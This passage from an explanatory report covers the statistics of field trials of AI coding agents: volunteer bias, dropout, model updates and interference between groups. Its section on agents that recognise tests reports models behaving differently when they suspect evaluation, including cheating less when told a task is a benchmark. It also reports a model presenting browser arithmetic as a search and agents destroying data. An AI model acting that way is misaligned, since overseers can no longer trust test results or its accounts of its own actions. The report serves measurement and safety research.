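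| Drop-out | Engineers leave after the agent damages their work | Too high | Too low |
| Drop-out | Baseline engineers leave because they want the agent | Probably too low | Unclear |

### Volunteers, payment and safe drivers

Participation in a road trial is usually voluntary, so recruitment methods affect who takes part. FOT-Net gives the example of paying €500 to everyone who completes a study, which may attract people on low incomes and insult people on very high ones. In a company, access to the agent may be a stronger incentive than money. Engineers who want access will volunteer, and they will probably also put the most effort into learning to use the agent.

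Teams also exclude people on purpose. The FESTA Handbook advises choosing drivers who pose no risk to themselves or others, but warns that this may bias the results. A company testing an agent could easily do the same by leaving out engineers who have lost data before. If those engineers were 10% of the staff and caused half of all destructive actions, the trial would underestimate the rate of destructive actions by about 44%, assuming everyone does the same number of tasks.

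Allcott (2015) describes an example from medicine in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*. In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation on the carotid artery in the neck, and admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates. The results were good, and use of the operation nearly doubled. Death rates were then found to be significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, so drugs might have been the better choice for some patients.

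L3Pilot, the European project on automated driving, had to use safety drivers and some of the car makers' employees as participants. Innamaa and colleagues recommend using the same recruitment criteria at all test sites and choosing participants who reflect the population of interest, such as future customers. Similarly, the first users of a coding agent are often its supplier's engineers. They may know which requests the agent handles badly, and they can ask the people who built it for help.

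A team can measure some of these differences, even though it can't remove them all. FOT-Net suggests recording participants' personality and attitudes and including them in the analysis as covariates, which are characteristics that might explain why results differ. One covariate for drivers is sensation seeking, which correlates with risky driving. The company could ask engineers how much they trust AI and how often they check its work. It should ask before the trial begins, because months of using a system can radically change such attitudes.

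FOT-Net asks teams to describe both the sample they planned and the one they obtained. A practical decision, such as using one make of car, can change who takes part. In an agent trial, the same could happen if the agent worked in only one code editor.

### METR's second experiment

In August 2025, METR began a new experiment to update its finding that AI slowed experienced developers down. Ten developers returned from the first study, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of open-source projects. METR again randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. By February 2026, it had data on more than 800 tasks but had concluded that the data did not reliably show AI's current effect.

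Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to being "heavily biased" in choosing tasks, and avoided those that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people, though METR thinks that higher expectations of AI mattered more.

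The earlier estimates, a saving of 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, are probably too low because the missing developers and tasks are likely to be those with the most to gain. The wide margins of error cover only random variation, so adding more tasks from the same developers would narrow them without changing this bias.

Selection continued after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is. Some developers also reported that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the times may not be for equivalent work.

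*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), gives some support to METR's explanation. The estimated time saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. However, this evidence is weak. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying alternatives, partly because it made the difference larger, and gave no margins of error. Also, no analysis of the submitted tasks can show what would have happened on the withheld ones.

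METR is considering several changes to the design:

- **Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.** More people might accept a few days without AI than several months.
- **Fixed tasks.** Developers could not withhold any, but they would no longer be doing their own work.
- **Assigning each developer to one condition.** Nobody would need to avoid particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.
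- **Observational data, such as records of how developers use AI.** These cover people who would refuse an experiment, but they provide no random comparison.
- **Questionnaires.** These are cheap and can reach many people, but the answers may be wrong.

METR has since run a survey, published in May 2026, in which technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that developers in the first study had misjudged their own speed. A survey doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it relies on people's own estimates of AI's effect, which the experiments were meant to avoid.

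### How much withheld tasks can hide

Suppose an agent saves 40% of the time on a quarter of an invented company's tasks and 10% on the rest, and that all tasks take equally long without it. The true average saving is

0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10% = 17.5%

Suppose the agent saves 40% of the time on a quarter of the tasks and 10% on the rest. If engineers hold back that quarter, the trial will show a saving of 10%. The error grows if the withheld tasks are also longer. If they take twice as long as the others without the agent, they make up 40% of the working time, and the true saving is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10%, or 22%.

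In a real trial, nobody would know the 40% figure. The company might know only that engineers withheld a quarter of their tasks. If it assumes that the agent saves between 0% and 80% on those tasks, and that all tasks are equally long, the average saving across all tasks lies between 7.5% and 27.5%. The trial's 10% is a lower limit only if the agent saves at least as much on the withheld tasks as on the others. That is plausible when engineers withhold tasks because they want to use AI on them, but not when they withhold tasks they consider too delicate for an agent.

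The 12-week trial in the running example largely avoids this problem. It assigns engineers rather than tasks and takes the tasks from the company's own tracker, so nobody has to submit tasks for random assignment. Engineers can still decide whether to use the agent, and the analysis has to allow for that.

### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

Some of the 300 engineers with access will ignore the agent, and some in the baseline group may use one through a private account. The intention-to-treat analysis described earlier keeps them all in their original groups, so it measures the effect of offering the agent. To estimate the effect of using it, the company has to account for which engineers in each group actually used an agent.

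Suppose that 70% of the engineers in the treatment group use an agent and 10% of those in the baseline group do, a difference of 60 percentage points. The treatment group needs 6% less time for its work. Because the company assigned the groups at random, each should contain about the same mix of people:

- About 10% would use an agent whether or not the company offered one.
- About 30% would not use one in either case.
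- The remaining 60% use one only if the company offers it. Statisticians call them compliers.

Only the compliers behave differently in the two groups, so they must account for the whole difference in time:

effect among compliers = 6% ÷ (0.70 − 0.10) = 10%

The division is valid only if assignment is random, nobody would use an agent only when the company did not offer one, and one engineer's use does not affect another's work. If the agent's code also saves time for colleagues in the baseline group, for example, the difference between the groups will understate the effect. To read the result as a percentage of the compliers' own working time, the company also has to assume that their work would take about as long as everyone else's.

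The offer must also affect the work only through use of the agent. This assumption fails, for instance, if the company gives the treatment group a training session that saves everyone 1% of their time, including those who never open the agent. The agent then accounts for only 5 of the 6 percentage points, and the effect among compliers is 8.3%.

Dividing by the 60-point difference also widens the margin of error. If the 6% has a margin from 2% to 10%, the compliers' 10% has a margin from about 3% to 17%, even if the company knows the difference exactly.

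The estimate also applies only to the compliers. Engineers who would find an agent on their own may well gain more from it, but they use one in both groups, so the trial cannot measure their gain. This problem grows as agents spread. If 90% of the treatment group and 60% of the baseline group used an agent, the compliers would be only 30% of the staff. It would also be hard to generalise from them, because they still would not have tried an agent without an invitation.

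### People who leave

Analyzing participants by the group they were assigned to requires an outcome for everyone, including those who leave. The FESTA Handbook tells teams to expect 10% to 15% of participants who are company employees to drop out, and notes that staff turnover at some commercial operations approaches 100% a year. People who stay may change jobs within the company and drive much more or less than before. Similarly, an engineer who becomes a manager halfway through an agent trial might stop writing code.

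Replacing someone who leaves after the first few days usually delays the trial, so the handbook recommends recruiting extra people at the start. To finish with 300 engineers per group after losing 15%, a company would need to begin with 353 per group. The invented company has only 600 engineers, so it would finish with about 255 per group. The smallest effect it could detect would rise from 0.23 to 0.25 standard deviations.

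Recruiting extra participants makes up for the precision lost when people drop out, but not for the bias. If the engineers who leave are those whose files the agent deleted, a larger trial will lose more of them. Removing reasons for leaving is better. The handbook gives the example of a test car that uses more fuel than the participant's own car, a cost the project could anticipate. It also suggests small incentives, regular contact and exit interviews.

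An engineer who stops using the agent can remain in the trial. The task tracker and audit logs still record the engineer's work, so the company can keep counting destructive actions under the original group. Outcomes go missing only when someone leaves the company, stops doing the kind of work under study or withdraws consent to the use of the data.

When outcomes are missing, the company can calculate bounds, which are the lowest and highest results that the missing data could produce. In this invented case, the outcome is whether an engineer had at least one destructive action during the 12 weeks:

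| | With the agent | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at the start | 300 | 300 |
| Engineers who left | 36 | 60 |
| Remaining engineers with a destructive action | 8 | 6 |
| Share if nobody who left had one | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Share if everybody who left had one | 14.7% | 22.0% |

The worst case for the agent combines its highest share with the baseline's lowest, which puts the agent's group 12.7 percentage points higher. The opposite combination puts it 19.3 points lower. This range is 32 points wide, the sum of the two drop-out rates (12% and 20%), so a larger trial with the same drop-out rates would have equally wide bounds.

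Bounds of this kind are valid but of little use for rare harms. Even if each group lost only 10% of its engineers, the range would be 20 points wide, while the harm affects only 2% or 3% of engineers. The company can narrow the range only by making further assumptions or by finding out what happened to the people who left. A short follow-up of those 96 engineers would be more useful than another month of data from those who stayed.

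The bounds for working time are tighter under one fairly mild assumption, that being in the baseline group makes some people leave and never makes anyone stay. In that case, about 24 of the engineers still in the agent's group (264 − 240) would have left if they had been in the baseline group. Because nobody knows which ones, the company compares the two groups twice, once without the 24 fastest engineers in the agent's group and once without the 24 slowest. Apart from chance, the effect for engineers who would have stayed in either group lies between the two results, but this method does not give an effect for the engineers who left.

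### Weighting the results to another population

The company can correct for some differences between volunteers and the rest of its staff by weighting the results. In a larger, invented company with 3,000 engineers, 600 volunteer for a trial, and half of them are randomly chosen to get the agent. A questionnaire shows that 80% of the volunteers are keen on AI, compared with 40% in a survey of all staff. The agent saves keen engineers 15% of their time and sceptical ones 5%.

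The average saving in the trial is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5%, or 13%. With the whole company's mix of keen and sceptical staff, it is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 5%, or 9%. The company gets the second figure by weighting each keen volunteer by 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and each sceptical one by 0.6/0.2, or 3. The arithmetic is the same as for standardising incident rates by kind of task.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it then depends heavily on the few sceptics who volunteered. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

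(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

For 480 keen and 120 sceptical engineers, this gives 600² ÷ 1,200 = 300. A trial with these 600 participants is therefore about as precise as one with 300 from a representative mix.

The method rests on two assumptions that Allcott sets out formally. First, every kind of person in the target population must have some chance of being in the trial. If engineers who refuse to use AI never volunteer, weighting cannot correct for their absence. Second, within each category, the agent must have the same average effect on volunteers as on others. Sceptics who join a trial of an AI agent may be more open-minded than those who don't, and the questionnaire might not measure that difference.

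In this example, the known difference in attitude biases the result by 4 percentage points. *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2019) relates a trial's total bias to the bias from such observed characteristics and to how strongly people's participation depends on the effect they would experience. If the volunteers joined because they expected to gain, for reasons the questionnaire missed, the total bias is probably more than 4 points.

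### Why ten good trials gave the wrong forecast

Allcott tested how well such corrections work for whole organisations. Opower ran a programme for US electricity suppliers, sending households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and gave tips for saving energy. Leaving a random group of households off the mailing list was easy, so almost every supplier that adopted the programme could run a randomised trial. The study covers 111 of these trials, with 8.6 million households.

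In the first ten trials, households cut their electricity use by an average of 1.7%. Allcott used records on 508,000 households from those trials to predict the results of the next 101, where the average cut was 1.26%. The prediction was 0.66 percentage points too high when it adjusted for household characteristics by regression, and 0.41 points too high when it reweighted the households instead. For a national programme, errors of that size would overstate first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

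A forecast that later sites would save as much as the first ten would also have been about 0.4 points too high, so weighting barely improved the forecast. The regression made it worse because homes with electric heating had saved more than others at the first sites and were three times as common at the later ones. It therefore predicted that savings would be larger at the later sites, but they were smaller.

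The early sites were favourable for several reasons, few of which involved deliberately picking places where the letters would work best. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 suppliers to get the first ten. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to agree, and their customers also responded more. Many suppliers started with their heaviest users, who had more to save. As a result, when a supplier expanded the programme, each new group saved on average 0.09 percentage points less than the last. The supplier characteristics Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline in savings from earlier to later sites.

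Choosing sites at random would have worked better. The effects at the 111 sites had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, so the average of ten randomly chosen sites would typically be off by about 0.45/√10, or 0.14 points. This is a third of the error from using the first ten sites. Randomised trials are still useful, because Allcott found that randomised results from other sites predicted a site's savings better than a non-randomised estimate from the site itself.

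### Are the first companies to adopt agents typical?

The workplace trials of AI tools described earlier took place mostly at large companies such as Microsoft, Accenture and Alibaba. These companies have thousands of employees doing similar work, and their systems can record that work and give a tool to a random share of staff. A small manufacturer with two programmers and no automated tests differs from them in most of the ways that could affect the results.

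The early results probably understate harm, because a company that can run a good trial is also likely to have good backups and colleagues who review each other's code. Whether they understate or overstate benefits is harder to guess, because experienced engineers at a technology company may get more out of an agent but may also need one less. Allcott notes that innovative organisations may already run other effective programmes, which leaves a new one less to improve. That may apply to Microsoft's engineers, who already had older AI tools.

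A decline like the one Allcott found would also be harder to notice with agents. Opower's letters stayed much the same from site to site, but a company that adopts an agent two years after another gets a much better one. Suppose the first companies save 20% of their time with an agent. Later companies would save only 12% with the same agent, but they save 20% with its successor. The published figures would stay at 20%, and readers might conclude that the type of company makes no difference. To separate the effect of the company from the effect of the better agent, a supplier would have to test the same version at early and late adopters at the same time.

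Practical advice on recruiting can make the problem worse. According to the FESTA Handbook, the ideal company for a trial with fleet drivers has many vehicles, high mileage and managers committed to the trial's aims. Such a company is more likely to finish the trial, but its managers may also train staff better and deal with problems faster than most would.

An agent supplier has a customer list, so it could draw companies at random from groups defined by size, industry and quality of backups. It would then have to persuade reluctant companies to take part, because a random draw is of little use if most of the chosen companies refuse. When evaluators of a US job training programme approached 200 sites about randomised trials, only 16 agreed. A supplier should therefore publish how many companies it asked and how those that refused differed from those that took part.

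## Change during the trial: users, software and agents that recognise tests

Random assignment makes the two groups comparable on the first day. Over the next 12 weeks, the engineers learn to work with the agent, the supplier may replace the model, and the two groups begin to affect each other's work.

### Learning, outside events and the people who run the trial

FOT-Net lists several threats to validity, which are things other than the system that could produce a trial's result. Besides outside events, which it calls "history", these include "maturation", the effect of experience. People usually get better at a task over several months, and a team may wrongly credit the system for the improvement. "Testing" is the effect of repeated measurement. Participants who take the same driving test three times get used to it, although continuous, unobtrusive recording mostly avoids this. "Experimenter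 bias" comes from contact with the researchers, for instance when a researcher explains the system patiently to participants they like and carelessly to the rest. The invented company can limit that bias by giving every engineer the same recorded briefing.

The baseline group controls for outside events and the experience that everyone gains, but not for the effect of learning to use the agent, which only one group does. The company would not want to remove that effect, but an average can hide it. If engineers save no time in the first four weeks, 10% in the next four and 15% in the last four, the average saving is 8.3%, while a manager planning for next year needs the 15% figure. Novelty can have the opposite effect if engineers try the agent on everything for two weeks and then lose interest. The company should therefore report each period separately as well as the total.

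A team can use a longitudinal design, which follows the same people throughout, to find out whether an effect changes over time. This is slow, and participants lose motivation, move away or fall ill. A cross-sectional design compares people with different amounts of experience at one time. It is quicker and cheaper, but the people may also differ in other ways. For example, an engineer who has used agents for two years may have started early because they like taking risks. FOT-Net adds that even a longitudinal study can show that a benefit faded without showing why, so the team should have a possible explanation in mind before it starts.

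### Drivers who use up the safety margin

One possible explanation is behavioural adaptation, in which people take more risk because a system protects them. In the best-known field study of it, the psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed a Munich taxi company's fleet for three years in the 1980s. Some of the taxis had anti-lock brakes, which let a driver brake hard and still steer, and the rest were otherwise identical. The fleet had 747 accidents during the study. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference could have been chance.

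The researchers also sent observers on 113 trips, posing as ordinary passengers. The observers did not know which brakes a taxi had, and the drivers did not know they were being observed. Drivers with anti-lock brakes took sharper turns, kept to their lane less accurately and got into more conflicts with other traffic. They apparently drove less carefully because they had better brakes.

Researchers disagree about how general this is. The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that people aim for a level of risk they are comfortable with, so a safety device will not reduce accidents for long unless it changes how much risk people want. Electronic stability control, which brakes single wheels to stop a skid, is strong evidence against that view, because it roughly halves the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash. A 1990 OECD review concluded that adaptation is common but usually cancels only part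 of a safety gain. James Hedlund, a road safety researcher, suggested in 2000 that whether people adapt depends on whether they notice the measure, whether it affects them, and whether they have a reason and the freedom to change their behaviour. The first factor distinguishes stability control, which most drivers never notice, from the brakes a taxi driver feels every day.

By Hedlund's criteria, engineers are likely to adapt to a coding agent. They see its safeguards whenever it asks for permission, save time by handing over riskier work, and can usually decide how much to hand over. Counting only destructive actions is unlikely to reveal this adaptation. If the ten destructive actions in the invented trial were split five, two and three across the three four-week periods, nobody could tell a trend from chance. The company can detect adaptation sooner by measuring things that happen every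 day, such as how many tasks with database access engineers give the agent and how long they look at each request before approving it.

### How new and experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some data of this kind. It covers millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, on which customers run their own agents. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code but can examine only individual tool calls on the API.

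The researchers measured how long each turn lasted in Claude Code, meaning how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by its user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across new model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

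The researchers also compared users by experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic explains this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. People who approve every step have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse a step instead. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

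Anthropic gives other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users may approve each step only because the agent asks for approval by default and they have not changed the setting.

A Claude model classified 998,481 tool calls from the public interface. It labelled 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% as having some human involvement. The 73% figure is probably too high, because manual checks showed that the model sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when there was none.

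### Do people change, or do different people stay?

The comparison by experience is partly cross-sectional, because the figure for new users includes everyone but the figure at 750 sessions includes only those who kept going. Anthropic published the study's curves on 18 February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, which is not typical.

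A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Of 1,000 new users, 200 are bold and skip approval in 50% of their sessions, and 800 are cautious and skip it in 12.5%, so the average rate is 20%. By session 750, only 110 of the bold users and 40 of the cautious ones remain, and the average rate is 40%. The rate has doubled, as it did in Anthropic's data, although no user has changed their habits.

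Real selection is unlikely to be that extreme, and the default setting gives people an obvious reason to change, so both processes probably contribute. To separate them, an analyst could take only the people who reached 750 sessions and check how often they skipped approval in their first 50. A rate of about 20% would mean that they changed, while a rate already at 40% would mean that the difference comes from who stayed.

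Following the same people does not remove the effect of software changes, because their later sessions used newer models and a product that Anthropic improves daily. A larger sample does not help if it includes few sessions from each person. A later Anthropic analysis of Claude Code, for example, covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each.

The invented company is in a better position because it knows who stopped using the agent and can follow all 300 engineers. It could also give the agent to a random half of them in week 1 and to the other half in week 7. In week 9, one half would have eight weeks of experience and the other two weeks, but both would be using the same model for the same kind of work. Any difference between them beyond chance would come from the extra experience.

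### When the supplier replaces the model

The trial so far has assumed a single model. If the supplier replaces it after six weeks, the company has two shorter trials, each with half the tasks. Invented results might look like this:

| | Weeks 1–6 (old model) | Weeks 7–12 (new model) | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent | 7 destructive actions in 5,000 tasks (1.4 per 1,000) | 3 in 5,000 (0.6) | 10 in 10,000 (1.0) |
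| Without the agent | 2 in 5,000 (0.4) | 6 in 5,000 (1.2) | 8 in 10,000 (0.8) |

The overall rate of 1.0 doesn't describe either model. The new model looks safer than the old one, but the engineers had six weeks of practice by the time it arrived, which could explain the difference. Chance could easily explain it too, because two equally safe models would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to three about a third of the time. For lasting data loss, the rule of three now gives each model an upper bound of 6 in 10,000 tasks instead of 3 in 10,000.

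The company can deal with updates in three ways, the simplest of which is to freeze the version for 12 weeks, if the supplier allows it. Updates then can't affect the result, but it may soon be out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests before release, came out on 24 July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed 39 days later. According to the second card, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. Nobody could predict from this whether Mythos 5.1 would delete more data or less.

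An agent's behaviour can also change while its model stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across several OpenAI models. For the median kind, the rate varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next. The largest changes, though, came with new models. Some of the variation within a model's life may reflect updates to its standing instructions, so a company that freezes the model should freeze those too.

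The second option is to randomise who gets the new model. When it arrives, 150 of the 300 engineers switch to it and 150 keep the old one. Both halves have had the same practice and work through the same weeks, so a difference between them comes from the model or from chance. Because each model has only half the engineers, the smallest detectable difference between the new model and the baseline group rises from 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations. Between the two models, it is 0.32.

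The third option is to let versions enter and leave the trial and analyse each separately, as platform trials do in medicine. A platform trial keeps one set of rules and one continuing control group while treatments are added and dropped. RECOVERY, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments, enrolled its first patients in March 2020. By June it had shown that the steroid dexamethasone reduced the share of hospital patients who died within 28 days from 25.7% to 22.9%. It then tested other drugs with the same organisation and main outcome.

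In such a trial, the safest comparison is between each treatment and the control patients who joined at the same time. In the table, the new model's rate of 0.6 is 50% higher than the baseline in weeks 1 to 6, but 50% lower than the baseline in weeks 7 to 12. Only the comparison with weeks 7 to 12 is fair, because a rushed product release in those weeks could have led to more mistakes in both groups.

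Freezing the agent's version during the trial is probably best if a company only needs to decide whether to have an agent at all. A company that expects to update its agent every few months would do better to run a platform trial and randomise each new version when it arrives.

### Are trials too slow for agents?

Some developers would object that any trial is too slow, because the model may have a successor by the time a company has run a 12-week trial and analysed the results. METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers down, for example, was soon out of date.

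Most of the slow work in a trial does not depend on the model version. The company has to connect the logs, agree on what counts as a destructive action, obtain consent and set up a baseline group, and it can keep all of these when the model changes. OpenAI already reuses its measurements in this way, as Williams and colleagues describe in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Before a release, they take recent conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. They count misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often it will occur after the release, then check the forecast by applying the same procedure to real traffic. They report that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

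Overall, the forecasts for one model, GPT-5.4, were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they did better for the kinds of misbehaviour that changed a lot. The overall result partly answers the objection, because it means many rates carry over from one model to the next, so old results keep some value. But some errors were large. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2.

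Replaying old work also has limits that only live use can overcome. OpenAI acknowledges that past conversations may not match what people ask of a more capable model, and that its method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. After replaying its archive with a new model, the invented company should therefore compare the live rates with the continuing baseline for several weeks.

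The objection is strongest for harms that develop slowly. If engineers take a year to become complacent, no trial can measure this for a model that is in use for only three months. But complacency is a habit of the engineers and may well persist when the model changes, so a company could still study it across several versions.

### Agents that recognise a test

A replay can also mislead if the agent behaves differently in tests. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI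 and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

These figures are best read as an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it during ordinary work. Li and colleagues also found that the scores depend on which model wrote the real transcripts. Every judging model rated Claude's transcripts as more natural than those of other models.

Whether awareness of a test changes an agent's behaviour matters more for measurement than the awareness itself. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For the later Claude Mythos 5.2, the company examined internal activity during automated audits and found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier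 models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The criticism is fair, because readers cannot correct a test result without knowing whether it is too good or too bad.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared tests of how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles with similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. The correct purpose and a false one moved the results in opposite directions. The models seem to do badly partly because they guess wrongly what the testers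 want.

A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests the opposite for one model. In a task that tempts the agent to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used one task, and its author calls it tentative. The added line also hints at the test's purpose, so the result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen.

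A company therefore cannot assume that a test overstates or understates harm, and has no standard correction to apply. It can instead measure the agent on real work. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, and 5.1% of those in which a model had rewritten the last reply. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, relying mainly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. These were chats, not agent runs, but the results suggest that using real requests removes most of the difference a model can detect between tests and real use.

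Another advantage of a field trial is that its tasks are real. If the agent mistakes 5% of ordinary requests for tests and acts differently, it will presumably do the same after the trial, so the measured rate still applies to later use. However, the trial can add its own clues. For example, the agent's standing instructions might mention the trial, or engineers might refer to it in their requests. To check for this, the company could have a model classify random samples from replay, the main test and later ordinary use as tests or real use. If the model labels 60% of the replayed tasks as tests but only 5% of the others, the company should trust the replay results less. If the rate is about 5% in both the main test and later use, recognisable clues are probably not distorting the main result.

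### When the two groups affect each other

Because the engineers share code, one engineer's agent can affect the results of colleagues in the baseline group. Statisticians call this interference. It also occurs when someone in the baseline group asks a colleague to run a task through the agent.

Agents can create work for the baseline group too. Suppose every engineer normally completes five changes a week, each change takes a colleague 30 minutes to review, and everyone does an equal share of the reviewing. If the 300 engineers with the agent complete 24% more changes, the increase estimated in the Microsoft study of command-line agents, each of the 600 engineers has 5.6 changes to review a week instead of 5. Reviewing then takes everyone in both groups an extra 18 minutes a week, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the extra work. If all 600 engineers got the agent, the extra reviewing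 would double to 36 minutes each.

Randomising whole teams lets the trial detect most of the added review time, provided that engineers mainly review their own team's work. If 80% of reviews stay within the team, engineers on teams with the agent spend about 29 minutes a week more on reviews than those on other teams, which is most of the true increase of 36 minutes. The loss of statistical power calculated earlier is worth accepting when teams work on separate code, but not when they all edit the same files, because the groups will still affect each other.

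A trial can also measure the interference by varying the share of people who have the agent. A French trial of job-search assistance did this by randomly setting the share of eligible young jobseekers offered help in each of 235 local labour markets at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Those offered help found stable jobs more often, but partly because others in the same area who were not offered it found them less often. Comparing the two groups within each area would have overstated the programme's benefit, because those losses widened the gap between them.

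A company could likewise give the agent to nobody in some departments, half the engineers in others and everyone in the rest. Comparing engineers without the agent in the half-and-half departments with engineers in the departments that have none would show how the agent affects colleagues who don't have it. The invented company has too few departments for a precise estimate, but a supplier could run the same design across hundreds of customers.

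## What existing real-world studies of agents measure and leave out

The invented company has planned a trial with a baseline, a count of tasks, and logs from both groups. Organisations that already run agents rarely do all of this. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents and found that only 39% had compared their deployed agent with an alternative, such as existing software or people doing the work. Another 26% said no meaningful baseline existed.

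### How companies check the agents they run

Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey between April and November 2025. They received 306 responses and based their main results on the 86 that described agents in production or pilot use. Fifteen of the interviewed teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark, relying on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The other five built their own benchmarks, mostly from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

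The interviews help explain why baselines are rare. An agent often replaces a mixture of human procedures, old software and documents, and the teams found it hard to isolate one part to compare the agent with. One human resources agent, for example, took over work that people and software had shared. Feedback can also be slow. A team whose agent prepares insurance approvals learns of a mistake only when money is lost or a patient has to wait. A field trial avoids the first problem by comparing the agent with the old process as a whole. It can give the agent to a random half of the offices and compare how long approvals take in each half. The trial still has to run long enough for mistakes to surface.

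The sample leans towards the researchers' own circles. They began with contacts at large technology companies and widened the search from there, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They advertised the survey at a summit and a meetup on AI agents, in an online course run by Berkeley, and on social media. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and ask readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The numbers are also small because every question was optional, and only 31 people answered the one about evaluation methods. If the same 31 answered the question about baselines, the 39% figure represents 12 people, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 56%.

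The main results cover only agents that reached users. Among the respondents who had evaluated an alternative, 83% preferred the agent. But a team that made the comparison, found the agent worse and dropped it would not be among the 86. The 83% is therefore weak evidence of how often agents beat the alternatives.

Most of these agents also worked under tight limits. In the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and six of the interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change it. The agents used 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, so the ten-step figure is probably out of date. People checked the outputs of 74% of the agents, so many teams know how well the agent and its reviewer do together but not how the agent would do alone.

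*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products about their testing. Of these, 63% had low confidence that a model update improved the product, and about a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging it.

### The case for studying a few long tasks

Some researchers instead study very few tasks in great detail. Kapoor and colleagues, who tested whether an agent could publish an iPhone app, call such studies open-world evaluations. The tasks would typically take a person days or weeks, and people may help the agent past incidental obstacles. An evaluation can lack one of these features and still count as open-world.

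Kapoor and colleagues argue that a single success can show that something has become possible, which gives institutions time to prepare. They admit that a sample of one looks unscientific, but say researchers need a large sample to estimate how an agent does on average. The team told Apple about its result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers could use the same approach to flood the App Store. Long tasks are also too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. In one of the ten evaluations they surveyed, it cost about $20,000 for agents to build a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions.

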